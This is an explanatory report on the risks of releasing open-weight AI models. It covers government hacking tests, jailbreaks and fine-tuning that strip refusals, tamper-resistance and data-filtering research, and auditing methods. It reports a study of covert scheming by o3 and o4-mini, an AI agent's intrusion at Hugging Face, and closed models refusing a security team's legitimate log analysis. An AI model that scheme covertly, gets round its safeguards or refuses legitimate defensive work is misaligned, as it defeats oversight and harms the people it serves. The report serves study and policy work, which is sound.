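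A developer has full control until it publishes the weights. In August 2026 Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to find some problems, but users can try to remove any safeguard that Zhipu added to the weights.

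### The marginal-risk test

An open model that can help with a crime doesn't necessarily make the crime more common. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk relative to closed models and older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their test:

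1. Specify the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Suppose a new open model could help criminals write fraudulent emails. Criminals can already write them by hand or with a closed chatbot, and spam filters and bank checks stop many of them however well written they are. The release adds risk if the new emails get past defences that stopped the old ones, or if they become so easy to write that their number overwhelms those defences. A test that only checks whether the model will write such an email provides only part of the evidence needed to show that added risk.

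In a summary of the work for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the researchers call an MIT study of open models a cautionary tale because it didn't compare the models' risks with those of closed models or web search. They also argue for looking at every step that leads to harm, since protecting the target may be easier than restricting the model.

The test helps explain why experts disagree. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. One researcher could therefore show that a model gives dangerous answers while another showed that existing defences would stop the attack, and both could be right. In 2024 they concluded that there was too little research on cyberattacks and bioweapons to say how much risk open models added in those areas. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that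 marginal risk was the right measure. Government testers have since produced much better evidence on hacking.

### How AISI measured the gap in hacking ability

AISI tested two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways. First it gave them 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill in an area such as cryptography or web security. Of these, 18 need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

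GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

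From these results AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The new range understates V4-Pro's lag on the network test, which was more than seven months. V4-Pro did worse on that test than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it came out.

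AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. When a model stalls on a network, the results also don't show whether it lacks a particular hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one network attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Lower prices matter to criminals who try many targets and need only a few to be badly protected. The figures are rough because AISI ran the open-weight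 models on other companies' services, so actual costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' abilities because it didn't tune its set-up for them. It also warns that the gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and the open-weight models it tested had not matched them.

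### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in US government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was about level with that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of the best closed models available at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, compared with 48% for Opus 4.8, 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated a score of 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on a subset of the puzzles.

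AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench contains 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns credit for each milestone it reaches. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

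The 76% average for the leading US models and GLM-5.2's zero for code execution come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The other results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
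| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model the two institutes had tested, but it trailed the closed models by far more than it led the other open one. Small differences in ExploitBench scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's earlier test and 24% in this one.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models managed six or seven out of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody gives it a way in. Real networks are harder in several respects than the test network, The Last Ones, which has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there on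 purpose.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking might be a side effect of distillation. A US science adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data copied from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little advanced hacking. If this explanation is right, a closed provider's filters also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open models, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

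### Ability and access are different things

When the institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed models, they switched off the filters that normally run around the closed ones to measure the most that each model could do. The public gets the closed models with those filters on. The measured lag is therefore a gap in ability. The gap in what a member of the public can get the models to do may be smaller, or the open model may even be ahead.

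CAISI's tests show that GLM-5.2's refusals do little to prevent misuse. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without stating a bad purpose. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either. CAISI calls its refusal results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompts and did not remove the safety training from the weights.

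Attackers are hard to tell from defenders in cybersecurity because a security team testing its own systems makes many of the same requests. A closed provider can look at the account, its history and the pattern of its requests, though it will still make mistakes, whereas a downloaded model can respond only to the text of the prompt.

### Later results from Epoch AI and AISI

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, which is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI uses its own index and tested a later model than AISI did, so the two estimates don't show that the gap grew between July and October, though the closed models' jump in April may have widened it.

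Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A software maker can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which is the kind of defence that counts in the marginal-risk test.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports AISI's December 2026 results on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, one will be able to do the same in 2027, and its developer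 will not be able to monitor who uses it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days.

### Biology

The evidence on biology is much more limited. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and closed US models a private set of sensitive biological questions, with the closed models' usual filters running. GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the closed models and gave more relevant detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

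CAISI measured whether the models answered and how detailed the answers were. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a confident wrong answer may hinder a would-be attacker. It also didn't compare the answers with what someone could find in a library or with a search engine. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to discuss these topics than the closed models are, but not that releasing its weights made anyone more able to cause harm.

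The hacking results can't show whether open weights make biological attacks easier, as AISI says of its own tests. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so testers can watch a model carry out the whole attack in a simulation. A biological attack also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so testers would have to find out whether people get further in a laboratory with an open model than with a closed model or a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was too little research, and that still seems right for biology.

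### What attackers use

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that the tools have become cheap to run when combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC names both open models and resold access to closed ones, but gives no figures for how many attackers use each.

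The tools are agent programs that security companies wrote to test their clients' defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch counted 8,105 computers running them, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. Attackers reportedly used one of the tools against the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting well-known kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least for now.

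The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground criminal forums between February and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). Getting closed models to ignore their safety rules was still the most popular AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three-quarters. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also rose sharply, especially among skilled members. Some members rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some modify models to stop them from refusing.

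Bitsight also found someone selling an automated attack tool that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, whose owners pay the bill. Closed weights don't help much against this kind of theft until the provider or the owner notices and cancels the key. Forum posts aren't attacks, though, and people may talk most about whatever is new.

Many of the documented cases of misuse involve closed models. Lawfare describes a report by OALABS Research on one hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take expertise and computing power to run. Lawfare says open-weight models speed up the work of expert users but can't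 yet run whole campaigns by themselves.

Published cases probably understate the role of open models, so counting cases would make closed models look worse than they are. OpenAI and Anthropic can see misuse on their own servers and report it, but nobody can similarly monitor a model running on a hacker's rented machine. Victims usually see what the attacker did without learning which model helped.

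### The test applied to Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release is a useful case for the marginal-risk test. The threat here is a moderately skilled criminal who wants to break into poorly secured small companies. Before Moonshot published the weights, this criminal could download GLM-5.2, buy stolen access to a closed model, or use ordinary hacking tools. Four publicly released closed models had already completed The Last Ones. Basic security would stop most attempts whichever model the criminal used.

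K3 gets six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, and it sometimes finishes the attack. This gives meaningful help to someone who can't get reliable access to a closed model, but little to someone who can, since the best closed models finish the attack far more often. Defenders' work doesn't change much either, because the same precautions work against both. On this evidence, K3 on its own added a modest amount of risk, but this estimate is very uncertain because no one has measured how often criminals succeed with it against real companies.

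One weakness of the test is that each release changes the comparison for the next. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and some later open model will probably reach step 32 most of the time. Each might add only a little to the one before, so a government that approved them one at a time could accept a large increase without deciding to. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the previous model, would show the total increase.

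The comparison with closed models also assumes that attackers will keep their access to those models. If providers get better at detecting stolen API keys, they can cut attackers off, and open models would then make a bigger difference to misuse.

### When defenders need an open model

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the opposite problem. An AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend in July 2026 and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The security team wanted language models to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what had happened.

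The team first sent the material to leading closed models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a security team from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

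Hugging Face did not know at first which model the intruder had used. According to Fortune (2026), it was a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. The models that refused to help the defenders were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. In this case, closed models carried out the attack and an open-weight model helped the company recover.

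One incident can't show which side gains more from open weights. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to set up GLM-5.2 during an emergency, which few hospitals or small firms could do. It also hosts open models, so it has an interest in their success. But it wrote in its report that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams access with fewer filters.

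Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, who calls the claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

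The two views partly concern different defenders. A company such as Hugging Face can put a new open model to work almost as fast as an attacker can. A hospital that takes months to install an update gains little from being able to download the same model as its attackers. It benefits more from the months in which only closed models have the newest abilities, provided it uses that time to prepare.

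### Does a model's size limit misuse?

All three open-weight models in the government tests are too large for a home computer. But renting a suitable server for 48 hours at 2026 prices costs about $2,100 for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, the precision CAISI used, and about $4,200 for Kimi K3. An organised criminal group could easily afford either.

Attackers can buy access to a model instead of setting up a server, so they need neither the hardware nor the skill to run it. Bitsight found a reseller offering GLM access at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official API. Walton's point about expertise and computing power still holds for people who want a private copy with its refusals removed, and those requirements probably keep out many beginners. But they will keep out fewer as more resellers appear.

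Size isn't a good guide to hacking ability either. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as GLM-5.2, but did worse on AISI's tests. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu attributes every improvement to further training. In October, GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index, ahead of larger ones. A rule based on parameter count that allowed GLM-5.2 would also have allowed GLM-5.3.

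Small models could still make misuse harder to trace or stop, because they can run on a laptop. Someone who rents a server leaves a payment record and has an account that the cloud company can close, even if the company never sees the prompts. But models that fit on a home graphics card are furthest behind on long, complicated tasks, such as breaking into a network. The government tests of GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 don't show how well a model of that size can hack.

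## Can safeguards last once the weights are public?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. The download doesn't include the provider's filters, so developers who want lasting protection must build it into the parameters in some other way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal slow and expensive. The best results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but researchers have shown them only in small models.

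### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

When a model refuses a request, the knowledge it withholds is still in its parameters. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The goal was for the models to know nothing about the parts of biology most relevant to biological weapons.

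The team used a language model to build a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter deleted the rest. A milder version used a small classifier model to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

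The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, which scored each answer separately so the model couldn't compare them, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still did as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

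The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps (parameter updates, each made after a batch of examples) and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Defences that developers add after the main training failed more than ten times sooner. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. Many people fine-tune models for harmless reasons and could remove a safeguard by accident.

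In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The team's attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $180 at the price Nebius listed in May 2026. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If so, filtering could mean that misuse requires tens of thousands of dollars more and some expert help. That would stop most lone novices, but not a government or a well-funded group.

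Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It doesn't reliably stop toxic language, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while abusive language requires no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering works against hacking, because the skills attackers need are so closely tied to ordinary programming and to defending computers. The evidence that open models help attackers is strongest for hacking, so filtering, the most durable safeguard, may not work where it would be most useful.

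### When the missing material is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A user could therefore supply the missing knowledge by giving the model a textbook or connecting it to a search engine.

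This may not help an attacker much, because someone who has the textbook can read it without the model. But a model can explain and combine sources that a novice wouldn't understand. Human experts search more effectively than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of models. They know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject makes worse use of search results on complex tasks.

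Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the team both trained the models further and supplied the text.

The team also trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. It found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

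### Training a model to resist later changes

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. Some methods simulate tampering during training and adjust the parameters to reduce its effect. Others, such as circuit breaking, disrupt the processing of harmful requests. These methods take much less compute than training a new model on filtered data.

Papers that propose these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that even the best defences of this kind last only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but direct comparisons also show that the early results were too optimistic.

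*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models had extra defences. The researchers graded each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help). They searched for the attack settings that raised this score the most for each model, but counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, an attack could score highly by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful.

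Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models with 8 billion parameters. Two of these defences cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to below 10%, and tampering still made those models give harmful answers.

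The early claims looked strong partly because the researchers making them chose the attacks. Several of the defences were designed for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a mild attack. With its settings tuned for that attack, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, harmfulness scores were at least 0.82 in every case for both Booster and the other defence in this comparison. A method like this might prevent accidental damage by a careless user, but it doesn't stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

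TamperBench measures whether models refuse, so its results aren't evidence against filtering, which removes knowledge. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods for resisting tampering might work better if developers applied them for longer, or during the main training instead of afterwards. They also think it may be impossible to remove some kinds of knowledge once a model has learned them.

### Testing for the worst case before release

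A developer that can't rely on its safeguards can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-OSS in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't afford to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI didn't release the altered versions.

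According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. "High" is a level in OpenAI's own risk framework that, in biology, means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| | Compared with OpenAI's closed o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
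|---|---|---|
| Biology | Slightly better on one of four internal tests, worse on the other three | Generally the best, but often by a small margin |
| Hacking | Level or worse on every test | Not compared |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. The altered model also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. In hacking, neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Extra training in hacking barely helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

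OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model didn't reach the High level in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of GPT-OSS before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

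OpenAI didn't give DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's models the same extra training as GPT-OSS, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This probably made GPT-OSS look further ahead than it was. OpenAI may also have underestimated GPT-OSS, since it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a real attacker might do better. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

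A test before release also can't account for later improvements in training methods, which people could still apply to the public weights. Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps could add up to a dangerous level.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI or anyone else repeated this kind of test for an open release in 2026. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model apart from GPT-OSS whose developer had reported one, but their survey of developers' reports covers models only up to October 2025, before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo. AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its release, but only on hacking. Zhipu planned to spend its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 on the model's safeguards, which would not show what the model can do once someone has removed them.

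### Staged release and tracing modified copies

Launching a model through an API before releasing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, gives the developer time to watch for misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning service can also help, because the developer sees what customers try to turn the model into. They note that the developer would want to leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse. But a careful criminal can wait for the download, so a trial period with no observed misuse doesn't prove that a model is safe to release.

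A developer could also publish only part of the model. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still cut off access. This is slow for language models because the two computers have to exchange data for every token. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, and researchers don't know how much harder this becomes when more layers are hidden.

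Two other ideas are further from practical use. Locking a model to approved chips would need special hardware that many developers couldn't afford. A developer could also encrypt a model so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed, but this is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about the size of the first transformer in 2017.

Once the weights are public, the developer can at best try to find out where they go. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers are working on several ways to identify such copies:

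- A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights, or an unusual behaviour, that identifies the original model. Common changes such as quantisation, fine-tuning and merging two models can make current watermarks undetectable.
- Heritage inference compares the weights of different models to work out which came from which. Mapping a site the size of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods don't handle models made by merging several others.
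- Proof of training uses cryptography to show how a developer trained a model, for example that it left out certain data. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far too much computing power today.

These methods could help a hosting site find and remove dangerous versions, or help investigators learn which model an attacker used, but they can't stop someone from running a copy on a private computer.

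### Where methods are missing

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in five groups. They also checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, to see which safeguards the developers described.

| Group | Open problems | Developers reporting work on it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
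| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter in many languages and for larger models; whether models can work out dangerous skills from harmless text | 6 |
| Resistance to change | Methods that survive strong attacks; planting false beliefs without side effects; stopping models from using harmful material in the prompt | 0 |
| Tests of altered models | Standard benchmarks; which changes to test; which attacks are worth running; how to test thousands of models | 1 |
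| Staged release | Protecting the hidden part of a split model; making split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical | 0 |
| Tracing | Durable watermarks; family trees for whole sites; affordable proofs of training | 0 |

The last column could understate what companies do, because a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. It could also overstate what they do, because some of the six reports contain only a sentence or two about data, and some describe data for fine-tuning rather than for the main training. The researchers looked only for safeguards that matter specifically for open weights. Several of the companies also publish separate filter models, but anyone running the main model can leave them out.

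Casper and colleagues argue that companies currently have little incentive to build safeguards that resist some tampering. These safeguards cost money to develop, and the developer can't promise that they will last.

### Do the results carry over to much larger models?

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Refusals do seem to remain weak in larger models. In a few early tests, Hossain and colleagues found Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at least about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter versions.

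The evidence on filtering is mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of an article that mentioned a disease. They calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The effect of filtering grew steadily with model size.

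However, larger models needed less further training to recover the missing skill, measured as a share of the compute used in their original training. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could stop becoming more effective as models grow, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or from a few in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

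Larger models also train on more text, so more dangerous text gets past the filter. The Qwen3 models, for example, trained on 65 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used, so a filter that missed the same share of dangerous text would let through 65 times as much. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can make up for this, but it also removes useful text and somewhat weakens the model's general ability.

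There is little evidence on filtering in much larger models, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B provides some. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on general tests and on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't had the same cuts, so the cuts had no clear effect. But this was a much weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because it left a lot of biology in the training data.

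A proper test of data filtering would mean training a very large model twice, with and without the dangerous material, and then trying to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered model. Few organisations could pay for that. A developer that filters its data may learn only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and would have to start again or release the model anyway.

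## What can auditors learn from the weights?

An audit is a structured check of a model, usually by people who didn't build it. An auditor who can only send prompts can find faults but can't show that there are none. An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model and record what happens inside it, and anyone can do this with an open-weight model. But the weights don't contain the training data, the developer's test results or any record of how people use the model, which auditors can usually get only from the developer or provider.

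### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against the usual practice of only letting outside auditors query a closed model, which it calls black-box access. White-box access covers the weights and all of the model's internal computations as it runs. The paper counts fine-tuning as white-box access, but some providers sell it through an API without sharing the weights, so the table lists it separately.

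| Access | What the auditor can do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | Finding failures that a prompt can trigger |
| Queries with fine-tuning | Also train a copy that stays on the provider's computers | Finding abilities that refusals hide |
| Weights and internal activity | Record and change the numbers inside the model | Stronger attacks, and study of what the model represents |
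| Data, code and staff | Read training data, source code and internal test results, and interview employees | Tracing faults to their causes and checking the developer's conduct |

An auditor may have access to a model's weights but not to the company's documents, or the reverse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also treat the time an auditor gets as a separate matter, because outside evaluators often have too little. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

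### What queries can show

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹ different ten-token prompts. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them and have to guess which ones matter. Casper, Kolt and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. When a request is refused, an auditor also can't tell whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it.

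Auditors can still learn a lot by querying a model. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but did less well at resisting jailbreaks. Both companies relaxed some of their external filters for the exercise, something an ordinary customer can't ask for.

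Queries can also show how models are related. Li compared models' wrong answers about obscure facts and found that models with shared weights tend to make the same mistakes. This can help distinguish a further-trained version of a model from one the developer retrained from scratch.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any useful audit. Querying a system tests how it behaves in practice, works on any design and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

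### What fine-tuning can show

Fine-tuning lets an auditor check whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but refuses such requests. OpenAI did this with GPT-OSS-120B before releasing the weights, and anyone who has them can now repeat the test.

An auditor can also train a model to behave better and measure the difference. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes such a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers tested for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

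Some serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. An outsider who could only query the finished models would have seen the low rates but not the earlier, higher ones.

### What the weights and internal activity can show

With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the probability of a harmful answer, and repeat this to build a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. These prompts often look like gibberish, so people would be unlikely to find them by hand. Casper, Kolt and colleagues report that researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

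Auditors can also study the vectors that pass between a model's layers. For example, to check whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users, they can train a simple classifier to guess a user's politics from the vectors. If no classifier can do so, the model probably isn't using the information. This failure is stronger evidence than a few hundred answers that look fair, but it may only mean that the auditors looked in the wrong place.

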